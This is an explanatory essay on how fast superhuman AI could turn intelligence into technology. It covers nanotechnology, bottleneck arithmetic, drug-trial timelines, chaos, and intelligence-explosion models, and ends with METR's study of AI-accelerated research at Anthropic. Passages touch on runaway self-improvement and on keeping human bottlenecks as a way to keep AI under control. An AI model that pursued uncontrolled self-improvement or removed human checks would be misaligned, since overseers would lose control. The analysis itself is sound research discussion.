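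In May 2026 a team reported building carbon structures by mechanosynthesis with "simultaneous spatial and chemical control", according to a passage that Clark (2026) quotes from their paper in *The biggest advance in Nanotechnology in decades*. The team reversed the usual arrangement by using a silicon chip as the probe and placing the molecular tools on the surface below it. This avoided an old problem with scanning probes, that nobody knows the tip's exact shape. Clark asked Google's Gemini to assess the paper, and it gave the success rate as 93 percent.

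Smalley doubted this sort of reaction, so his list is now longer. But if every step succeeds 93 percent of the time, the chance that 100 steps in a row succeed is about 1 in 1,400. The 7 percent failure rate is seven million times the rate Drexler allowed for his simplest assembler. The comparison is a little unfair, because someone who notices a failed attempt can sometimes try again. The team also worked in a vacuum at very low temperatures, with one probe, and had not shown how to reload the tools automatically.

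DNA has the opposite strengths. In 2006 Paul Rothemund, at the California Institute of Technology, mixed a virus's DNA strand of about 7,000 units with some 200 short strands. Each short strand stuck to chosen parts of the long one and pulled them together, folding it into a star or a smiling face about 100 nanometres across. Billions of copies formed at once in a drop of liquid. In 2018 a group in Munich attached a 25-nanometre DNA arm to a plate 55 nanometres wide and used electric fields to swing it to a chosen position within milliseconds. But Rothemund could place details no closer than about six nanometres apart, dozens of times the length of a chemical bond, and DNA is much less stiff than diamond.

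Proteins offer finer control, and AI has made them far easier to design. In 2025 David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported enzymes with shapes unlike those of any natural enzyme of the same type. The group used an AI model to build each protein around a small set of atoms that had to be in the right places for the reaction. The measured structures matched the designs to within 0.1 nanometres on average. The best enzyme's efficiency, a measure of how well it finds and converts its target, was 2.2 × 10⁵ per molar per second. That is about typical for a natural enzyme, although the researchers chose a target that was easy to split.

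In a 1981 paper quoted by Freitas and Merkle, Drexler predicted that the ability to design proteins would "open a path" to machines that position molecules with atomic precision. His book *Nanosystems* ends with a plan that works backwards from diamond-like factories to what people could make first. Molecules that assemble themselves in liquid would lead to simple machines that work in liquid. Those would make better machines with dry interiors, and diamond-like parts would come only after that. AI has brought the first steps much closer, but nobody has yet used soft machines like proteins to build hard ones.

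### Whether AI could finish the job

Early predictions of when molecular nanotechnology would arrive were much too optimistic. Freitas and Merkle suggested 2015 to 2019 for the first molecular assembler or factory. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected full molecular nanotechnology around 2025 and superhuman AI a few years later.

In *The slow road to digital matter*, published on Soft Machines, Richard Jones, a British physicist who has studied the proposals for more than twenty years, asks what went wrong with them. He thinks the practical difficulties were greater than Drexler's followers realised. Some supporters instead blame a hostile scientific establishment. Jones doesn't find this convincing, because proving a Nobel laureate wrong would greatly help a scientist's career, and a quarrel in America would not have stopped researchers in China.

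In 2005 Jones listed six problems with molecular nanotechnology, and he thinks there has been little progress on them since. The surface of a tiny piece of diamond may rearrange itself into a different form of carbon. Heat makes parts vibrate, so they may not fit together well enough to work. Friction may be far worse than the calculations suggest, because small parts have a lot of surface for their volume. A molecular factory also needs a motor, and it has to let raw materials in while keeping every stray molecule out. Finally, someone has to build the first such factory.

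Jones also suspects that Drexler took the wrong lesson from biology. In a cell, random motion never stops, surfaces stick together, and water is so thick at that scale that nothing coasts. Living things use these conditions by letting molecules assemble themselves and change shape. The particles that carry RNA in Covid vaccines work on similar principles. Drexler's machines would work against those conditions or avoid them by operating in a vacuum. This criticism seems stronger against robots that swim through the blood than against a sealed factory, which would not have to work in water. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who had once expected Drexler's machines to transform the world, wrote in July 2026 in *Nanotechnology* that molecular technology kept improving, but in ways much more like chemistry than clockwork.

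Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could probably overcome these problems, which they see as mostly solvable by thinking. They don't expect the necessary testing to take very long. Jones, responding to such hopes, says it isn't clear that AI will help if the obstacle is a mistaken idea of how to build at this scale.

A superintelligence, however, could avoid Drexler's mistake by abandoning diamond gears and designing something closer to a cell, made of better materials than evolution had to work with. Jones's objections cast doubt on Drexler's particular machines, but they do not show that nothing comparable is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares also have less evidence than they need. A superintelligence could use calculation to pick a promising surface from a million candidates, but it would still have to test whether the real surface stays as calculated. The 2026 experiment tested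 only one small part of what a factory would have to do.

### Which would come first

In 1998 Bostrom thought that either nanotechnology or superintelligence could come first, and that either would lead fairly soon to the other. A superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly, and nanotechnology should make it easy to build computers more powerful than a human brain. Programmers might then produce a superintelligence with neural networks within a few years, or copy an outstanding person's brain into a computer and run it faster.

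He thought nanotechnology alone would bring fast progress but no singularity, because an assembler can build a complex machine or medical instrument only after someone has designed it. He also expected several years to pass before most products came from nanotechnology. Vinge agreed, and expected tools and design problems to become so complex that overall progress would level off.

Bostrom thought that superintelligence alone might be enough to change much of what matters radically and very quickly, especially if we count thinking and conscious experience. A superintelligence would not need a molecular assembler to prove theorems and write software far beyond our abilities. But he thought the wildest outcomes, such as converting the whole planet into computing hardware within days, would probably not happen without nanotechnology.

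AI has so far improved enormously on ordinary computer chips, which makes nanotechnology look less necessary for its progress. Protein-design software also falls between Bostrom's two cases. It is nowhere near a superintelligence, but it already does some of the design work that he and Vinge expected to hold nanotechnology back. If narrow programs like this could do most of that work, nanotechnology might develop much faster than either of them expected, without anyone creating a superhuman mind.

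### Incomprehensible or merely powerful

Freitas's design for an artificial red blood cell shows what a mature nanotechnology might offer. The cell is a sphere a thousandth of a millimetre across, with walls of diamond or a similar crystal, and it holds oxygen at 1,000 atmospheres. By his calculation, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells, so a person with enough of them could hold their breath for about four hours. The cells would work like tiny diving cylinders, though an onlooker might well call the result magic.

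The same is true of most of what Drexler proposed. His gears, conveyors and arms obey physics that people understood in 1992, and he chose them partly because they were easy to analyse. If they worked, people would find them hard to believe but could explain them fairly easily.

Products that a superhuman mind designed for the same factory could be much stranger. Biologists have already built something they didn't fully understand. In 2016 Craig Venter's team made a bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any other known organism that can grow on its own in a laboratory. They had written out its whole genetic code and removed everything they found it could do without, but they still didn't know what 149 of the remaining genes did. Similarly, someone with a superhuman design for a nanomachine could know where every atom goes without knowing what many of the parts are for.

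## How fast greater intelligence turns into new technology

Someone with a perfect design for a nanomachine would still have to build and troubleshoot it, pay for a factory and persuade people to buy the product. Much of this work has to be done in the outside world, which limits the speedup Vinge expected from superhuman minds running tests in their heads. The philosopher Max More made this objection in Hanson's 1998 discussion and predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity".

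More had no doubt that machines would reach human-level intelligence. But he thought a mind that worked like a person's, only much faster, would still have to run experiments and wait for results. It would also need money, and help from people and companies that worked at their usual pace. He thought a few such minds would make little difference, while millions working together would bring swift improvements but no sudden break. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly rose, because they first had to reorganise their work around the machines. He allowed that physical change might not take so long if advanced robots and nanotechnology arrived before superintelligence.

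The physicist Gregory Benford objected that any singularity becomes non-singular once you add "a simple resistive term", and that there always is one. He had in mind glitches, power failures and the anger of people left behind. Whether he was right depends on how the resistance grows. If technology has level x and improves at the rate x², then starting from 1 it reaches 2 after half a unit of time, 4 after another quarter, and infinity after one unit in total. Resistance proportional to x changes the rate to x² − kx, but technology that starts above k still becomes infinite in a finite time. If the resistance grows as x³, the rate is x² − cx³, and technology levels off at 1/c. So resistance prevents a singularity only if it eventually grows faster than the progress it opposes. Resistance from power failures might not grow that fast, but resistance from a lengthening queue for laboratories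 could.

### The bottleneck formula

Computer engineers have a simple way to calculate how much a slow step matters, known as Amdahl's law. Suppose that a job takes one unit of time and that greater intelligence makes a share p of it s times faster. That share now takes p/s, and the rest still takes 1 − p. The whole job speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/s).

A ten-year project might consist of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for things to grow, dry or arrive, so p is 0.9. If the thinking goes 100 times faster, it takes about 33 days, and the project takes 1.09 years, a gain of about 9.2. Thinking a million times faster would raise the gain to only 9.9999, and faster thinking alone can never bring it past 10. Halving the wait instead, with thinking still 100 times faster, would cut the project to 0.59 years, a gain of about 17.

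The formula gives the time for one project, assuming the steps stay the same. A cleverer mind might find a way to skip a step. It might also run a thousand projects at once and produce a thousand results in the same 1.09 years that one project takes.

### Amodei's five limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, tried to list what would still limit progress once intelligence was plentiful. He imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expected its effect to fall somewhere between transforming the world within days and making little difference. More intelligence wouldn't help where something else was in short supply, just as more pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes.

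Even a superintelligence would have to wait for experiments, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and many experiments depend on the result of an earlier one. A lack of data might also slow it down. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a superintelligence might help them mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. People also hold technology back through laws, habits and fears, which Amodei blames for much of the disappointing record of nuclear power and supersonic flight. His fifth limit is physical law, which restricts how fast anything can travel and how little energy a computer can use. He regards only this one as absolute. Given enough time, intelligence can find ways around the others, for example by inventing a test on cells that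 replaces a test on animals.

Amodei's best-known estimate is that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He thinks more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used to edit genes in general. Amodei concludes that they lacked insight more than experiments. His estimate rests on a guess that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

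The CRISPR story may lead us to overestimate how much insight matters, because we know in hindsight which idea worked. A cleverer biologist in 1990 might have thought of gene editing along with fifty other promising ideas, and would still have needed lab experiments to find out which ones worked.

Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress happening in ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years happening in one, although the average speed is the same. A series of experiments takes a minimum amount of time, however many other series run in parallel. Ten years allow several rounds of trial and error, while one year might not be enough for a single round with mice.

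### Pinball and the weather

In *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) worked out how far ahead anyone could predict a simple chaotic system. The system is a ball bouncing on a frictionless table among three round posts of radius R, at least a distance L apart.

Two balls travel on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. They hit a round post of radius R at slightly different points, where its surface faces directions at least d/R apart. Reflection doubles this difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. If the next post is at least L away, they are at least 2Ld/R apart when they reach it. With L at 5 centimetres and R at 2, each bounce multiplies the gap by at least five.

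An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, therefore grows to about 2.4 centimetres in 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a post, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next one. Someone who measures the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, and measuring it a million times more precisely adds fewer than nine more bounces. For something as heavy as a steel ball, quantum mechanics permits precision much finer than the width of an atom, though Heninger thought it did not. That extra precision would add only about ten more bounces, and the jiggling atoms in the posts would spoil the prediction anyway.

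People become very good at pinball even though the ball's motion is chaotic. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at ramps that return it to them, so they rarely depend on the chaotic part of the table. A commenter on *superintelligence is not omniscience* expected a capable machine to likewise choose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos, if it worked, would also show that humans can't make plans. *The Power of Intelligence* points out that a chaotic system's averages are often predictable. Chaos therefore limits what an intelligent machine can predict much more than what it can do.

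It can also be hard to tell where a chaotic limit lies. In 1966 Jule Charney and his colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Meteorologists came to believe that detailed weather forecasts could never reach much beyond two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged this using the weather model GraphCast. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the model's initial picture of the atmosphere until its forecast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 percent, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days.

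No forecaster could have done this at the time, because finding the adjustments required knowing the later weather. The adjusted starting conditions helped a second model, Pangu-Weather, much less. Its improvement peaked at 21 percent, on the fourth day, so many of the adjustments were probably cancelling GraphCast's mistakes. In a follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which improved its forecasts about as much.

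The two-week limit may well be too strict, but better measurements still extend forecasts slowly. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that reducing the initial error to a tenth of today's level would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics from around ten days to only about 15.

### Superhuman machines in a familiar world

In July 2026, soon after Fable's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, the economist Noah Smith wrote on his blog Noahpinion that people had clearly invented machines smarter than themselves, yet the world remained much the same. People still travelled to work, sat in front of computers and collected their pay, and there were slightly more long-distance truck drivers than ten years before.

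Smith discusses two explanations. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks such as governance, while the AI researcher François Chollet suspects that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. Chollet compares making a mind more intelligent to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because eventually the ball is so round that further polishing hardly matters. Smith thinks Chollet could be right, because a limited set of facts contains a limited amount of information, however clever the reader. For a similar reason, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections.

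Both explanations fit a world that had changed little by July 2026. Teslo's also fits the order of the changes. Machines have advanced furthest in mathematics and programming, where they can check much of their work within minutes and rarely have to wait for the outside world. But Smith suggests that people may already be close to the best possible performance in some kinds of thinking, such as deciding where to have lunch, and far from it in others, such as mathematics. That would produce much the same pattern.

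Smith also gives three reasons to expect large gains even if machines never become much smarter than the smartest people. First, people can build more computers and robots whenever they can afford them, whereas the supply of human minds depends on the birth rate. Second, AI could learn skills that nobody has managed to write down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. No single employee knows how to make them, because the process relies on countless small tricks known to different people. With enough sensors in a factory, AI might collect such tricks and suggest new ones. Finally, some parts of nature may follow patterns too complicated for a textbook but regular enough for a machine to use, as human language seems to.

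### More researchers, simulations and robots

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, while AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year. Even allowing for discoveries becoming harder and researchers getting in one another's way, they estimate that a thousandfold increase in research effort over ten years would bring more than a century's worth of progress at the recent rate. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort.

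MacAskill and Moorhouse give several answers to the objection that experiments take time. Overall progress is an average over all fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance rapidly even if medicine made no progress. Researchers could get more out of old data and replace some experiments with simulations. When a real experiment was necessary, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of thought to designing the best one. People could also run many more experiments at once, under AI direction, until robots took over the work. To be cautious, MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that physical obstacles raise the research effort required by another factor of ten, but they expect AI to supply far more effort than that.

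This assumes that enough extra intelligence can make up for any obstacle. In the bottleneck formula, the slow steps set a minimum time, which extra thinking can't reduce unless it changes those steps. A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold gain. If a tenth of the work cannot go faster, the overall gain stays below tenfold however fast the rest becomes. If only a twentieth of the work is slow, making the rest 19 times faster is enough. So the size of the slow share matters much more than whether research effort grows a thousandfold or a billionfold, and nobody has measured that share for technology as a whole.

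The point about averages is correct, but its importance depends on what people want from progress. Proving a century's worth of theorems in ten years would not give a hospital a new drug if the trials still took as long. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect less dramatic progress in drug development and particle physics.

Robots could shrink the slow share directly. In today's factories, adding machines eventually stops helping because there aren't enough people to work with them. If robots could do almost all skilled physical work, they could mine materials and build power plants, factories and more robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse think industrial output might then double every few years, or even every few months. Growth would start gradually because people would have to help build the first capable robots. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots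 to that of an extremely drunk person.

They expect robots to get cheaper with mass production, as solar panels did. The price of solar panels per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown 100,000-fold. The price therefore fell about 27 percent with each of nearly 17 doublings in capacity. Energy wouldn't run out soon, because people produce only about 0.01 percent as much energy as reaches Earth in sunlight. This is a serious answer to More, who had made an exception for a world that already had advanced robots. But it works better for some delays than for others, since robots that could build a laboratory in a week still couldn't speed up an experiment that depends on a mouse growing old.

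### A drug with dated stages

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows how much waiting can remain after AI has sped up a drug's design. The disease scars the lungs, and half of untreated patients die within two to three years. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target, the enzyme TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that it took about 18 months to get from finding the target to choosing a molecule for further development. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives the usual time as three to five years.

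The software couldn't do even this stage alone. The first molecules bound tightly to the enzyme, but laboratory tests showed that they dissolved poorly and that liver enzymes would break them down too quickly. The team had to improve them to get a usable drug.

| Stage | Who took part | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target to chosen molecule | No patients | About 18 months, ending around early 2021 |
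| Phase I, mainly for safety | 78 healthy volunteers | Results published March 2024 |
| Phase IIa, for safety and early signs of benefit | 71 patients | 12 weeks of treatment; results published June 2025 |
| Phase III, to test whether it works | 320 patients at 47 centres in China | 52 weeks of treatment; first patient treated by September 2026 |

The Phase IIa results were promising. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that after 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. But Insilico had divided 71 people among several groups, so each was small. *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) describes the larger study, which will measure how much lung capacity patients lose over a year. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9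 September that it had treated the first patient in that study.

Testing has therefore taken nearly six years so far. If the software had produced the molecule in an afternoon, Insilico would have saved only another 18 months. To apply the formula, suppose a drug normally takes 12 years, including four for design. Cutting the design stage to 18 months makes the whole process about 1.26 times as fast. Instant design would make it only 1.5 times as fast.

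Amodei argues that trials are slow mostly because most drugs barely work. The mathematics partly supports this, since the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. His example of a fast approval is the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which took nine months and which he thinks could have taken about two. But COVID was spreading so quickly that researchers could compare infections in vaccinated and unvaccinated people within months. Lung fibrosis progresses more slowly. A 12-week trial might still show that an excellent drug for it works, but the trial would miss any side effect that takes a year to appear.

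Simulated patients could remove some of this waiting, as MacAskill and Moorhouse hope. But researchers would first have to check the simulations against real patients, and there are few to check against when a drug acts on an untried target.

Researchers could also test many drugs at once, but the number of patients would limit how many, even if AI designed more. Ren and colleagues cite an estimate of 6.8 new cases of the disease per 100,000 Americans a year, or about 23,000 people. About 70 trials the size of rentosertib's would need all of them.

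Better choices about what to test could help more than faster trials. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If AI could reduce this to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many medicines. We can't yet judge from rentosertib whether that is likely. Its Phase III results will not arrive before late 2027, and they will be for a molecule designed with AI from around 2020.

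## When AI that improves AI leads to a sudden runaway

Most experiments in AI research run on computers and don't require recruiting patients, as medical trials do. Each improved model can also help with the next round of research. If greater intelligence can speed up its own growth in any field, it should do so in AI research. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, recalls that the singularity in Vinge's stories usually starts with an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, and that AI becomes godlike almost as soon as it passes some threshold of ability. In the simplest model of this process, one number determines whether progress runs away or slows down.

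### How long each doubling takes

Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and AI does all its research. The quality of the AI software is measured by how much research it does per day on those chips. Let r be the number of times this quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

1. To double the quality, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. The next doubling starts from a total that is 2^(1/r) times as large, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last one.
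3. The software is now twice as good, so it supplies effort twice as fast.
4. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last one.

If r is 2, this factor is about 0.71. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes eight and a half months, the third six months, and so on. The series 1 + 0.71 + 0.5 + … adds up to 1/(1 − 0.707), or about 3.4, so in theory infinitely many doublings fit into about three years and five months. The first ten, which make the software about a thousand times better, take all but the last 39 days of that period.

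If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the one before, and the first ten take almost 25 years. If r is exactly 1, the software doubles once a year forever, which is ordinary exponential growth.

Progress can be very fast even when r is below 1, as long as the company keeps adding chips. With r at 0.8, software quality eventually doubles four times for every doubling of the chips, so a company that doubled its chips every two years would then double the quality of its software every six months. In a runaway, each doubling takes less time than the last, even if nobody adds chips or people.

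### Why nothing becomes infinite

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a runaway growth curve to the history of world population. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed with a little over eight billion people alive. The philosopher David Thorstad uses the example in *Against the singularity hypothesis* to show how badly a curve that fits past data well can mislead. World population did grow at an increasing rate for much of the twentieth century, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but Thorstad cites a projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

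Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anyone who models runaway AI expects it to reach infinity. These modelers think the curve could fit for a while, perhaps while AI improves by many orders of magnitude, before progress reaches some limit. Vinge didn't predict infinite progress either, and everything he predicted could happen with r below 1. Even if AI only made AI research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

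Economists usually describe such growth with the equation A′ = kAᵖ, where A is the ability of AI, A′ is the rate at which it grows, and k and p are constants. The model with r has this form, with p = 2 − 1/r. Whenever p is above 1, A grows faster than exponentially and becomes infinite at a definite date. Under other equations, growth can be faster than exponential without A ever becoming infinite.

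Ord shows that AI's ability can eventually overtake every ordinary exponential yet remain finite at every date. For example, if A′ = A log A, where A is ability and A′ is its rate of growth, ability grows as an exponential of an exponential. This could happen if AI researchers helped one another a little, so that each one's output rose with the logarithm of their number.

Ord's more important point is that AI improves in steps, because someone has to design and train a new model before it can help with the next one. He calls the time each step takes the generation time. For ability to become infinite by some date, the generation times must add up to a finite total while the gains add up to an infinite one. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have no finite total, so AI's ability never becomes infinite, even if each step multiplies it by 2 to the power of that ability. But if the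 nth generation is only slightly shorter, at 1/n^1.01 instead of 1/n, the total is about 100, and gains of just 1/n at each step are enough to make ability infinite by then.

An infinity therefore requires generation times that shrink towards zero. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, imagined this for computer chips in 1985. If AI did the research and the first doubling of chip speed took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, so chips would be infinitely fast by the end of the fourth year. But before then, engineers would have to design, build and install a new generation of chips in a day, and later in a second.

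Some cycles of AI improvement are much shorter than others. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, while developing a better way of training a model from scratch takes months. An AI model can rewrite the instructions and tools around it in seconds, but Ord thinks this would soon stop helping if the model itself stayed the same.

Suppose that r is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, but every doubling needs a training run of at least a month. The eighth doubling takes just over a month, and each later one takes a month. The software then improves about 4,000-fold a year until it meets some other limit. This growth is exponential rather than ever-accelerating, but people living through it would have little reason to care about the difference. Ord finds a similar sequence plausible, in which progress speeds up as AI takes over the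 research, continues for a time at a much faster but steady rate, and finally levels off, possibly well short of the best intelligence that physics allows.

### Thorstad's doubts

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI might approach human intelligence, but he doubts that it would then quickly improve itself until it exceeded us by as much as we exceed mice. Intelligence that doubled every two years would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold, so most advocates of a singularity assume faster growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad considers claims like this extraordinary, and he argues that their supporters need very strong evidence that growth would stay fast through many orders of magnitude.

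He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. People catch the easy fish first, and each later one takes longer. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling of computer hardware performance about every two years, continued from 1971 to 2014 only because companies spent far more on research, and the progress they got from a given amount of it fell eighteenfold.

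Chips improved fast enough relative to research effort to meet the formula's condition for a runaway. In those 43 years hardware doubled about 21 times. To keep that pace while productivity fell eighteenfold, companies had to increase their research effort about eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of hardware, so r was roughly 5. There was no runaway because people did the research, and a new generation of chips didn't double the number of engineers. Companies also had to pay for ever more expensive factories.

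A runaway could therefore still happen as ideas get harder to find, if the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. AI software may differ from chips in this respect. Thorstad has a stronger argument when he asks for evidence that fast growth would last. Even if r is above 1 today, it could fall below 1 after ten doublings, when researchers have used up the best ideas.

### What METR found at Anthropic

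METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has made the closest outside study of the loop so far. Between August and October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, hiring and AI use.

METR mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure from the research group Epoch AI that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other companies reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR's final estimate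 was about twice the old rate for well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the speedup. Its staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. But AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

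Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80 percent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. Researchers at both organisations had that evidence and were still unsure how to interpret much of it.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tried to work out how much AI must be helping for progress to double. She works at METR but did not take part in the study. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on software efficiency. If computing power grew no faster than before, software has to account for the whole gain. If software had previously supplied half of all progress, it would have to improve three times as fast, since ½ + ½ × 3 = 2. Cotra allows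 for software improving two to three times as fast.

Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If it matters as much as their labour, the pace of software progress rises only with the square root of labour, so AI must multiply their labour by four to nine to double or triple that pace. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to around ten. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes for everyone else. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a twelvefold gain, which is close to her estimate.

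Cotra thinks that gains like these could compound extremely rapidly, but the square root in her calculation weakens the feedback loop. In the derivation with r, software twice as good supplied twice the effort. With the square root, it supplies only 1.41 times as much, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last, and a runaway requires r to be above 2. At r = 2, the doublings that previously fitted into 3.4 years would instead arrive once a year, and they wouldn't accelerate unless the company added chips.

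Davidson (2026), who studies intelligence explosions at Forethought, comes to a similarly mixed view in *Updates from METR report*. He divides the loop into stages: better models supply more research labour, which increases total research effort, which produces better models. METR's findings made the first stage look much stronger to him. They made the last look a bit stronger, because some recent progress seems to have come more easily than expected.

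The middle stage depends on how much researchers can do without more computing power, and Davidson changed his mind about this only slightly. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, so extra labour clearly helps. But a shortage of chips could still cap progress at several times today's pace. He concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but doesn't settle the question.

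### Harder work than the tests

Most of this evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Horizons had doubled every four months in the original results, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the update, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse when success depended on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

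Ord explains why even an infinite time horizon would not mean infinite intelligence. A system reaches an infinite time horizon when it never fails at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas.

The futurist Ramez Naam argued in September that an intelligence explosion is not imminent. In November, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he compared popular forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. He looked at the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. Task lengths extrapolated from test scores were 33 times what OpenAI had measured on its own work and 41 times Google's figure. The forecasts in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of an intelligence explosion, were more than 110 times both companies' figures.

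A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If horizons on tests and on real work both doubled every four months, real work would be about 20 months behind. Naam's stronger evidence is that the gap is growing. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than either kind of forecast implied. This covers only four months at one company, but if the trend continued, test scores would become a worse and worse measure of how close AI is to doing research alone.

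Narayanan doubts that the remaining steps will follow automatically. He was responding to an Anthropic chart that tracked several levels of automation. The highest level, which he took to mean full autonomy on individual tasks, was still at zero. He notes that many software companies now let AI write nearly all their code. They release products somewhat faster but still need engineers, and it is unclear how much better off their customers are. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day by the second quarter of 2026, but it also warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

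Narayanan expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify clearly enough to hand over. If even a twentieth of research had to continue at human speed, then under the bottleneck formula the overall gain could be at most 20 times. Doubling times would then stop getting shorter, just as they do with a minimum training time. To cause a runaway, AI would have to take over nearly all of that twentieth as well. Narayanan doesn't think it should, because he considers the human bottleneck essential for keeping AI under control. He also considers full self-improvement a better target for regulation than computing power.

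### What would count as a runaway

Faster progress does not by itself mean that a runaway has begun. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted straight lines and runaway curves to four measures of AI ability and checked which better predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but it seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A single good idea from human researchers can produce this kind of acceleration without any loop of AI improving AI.

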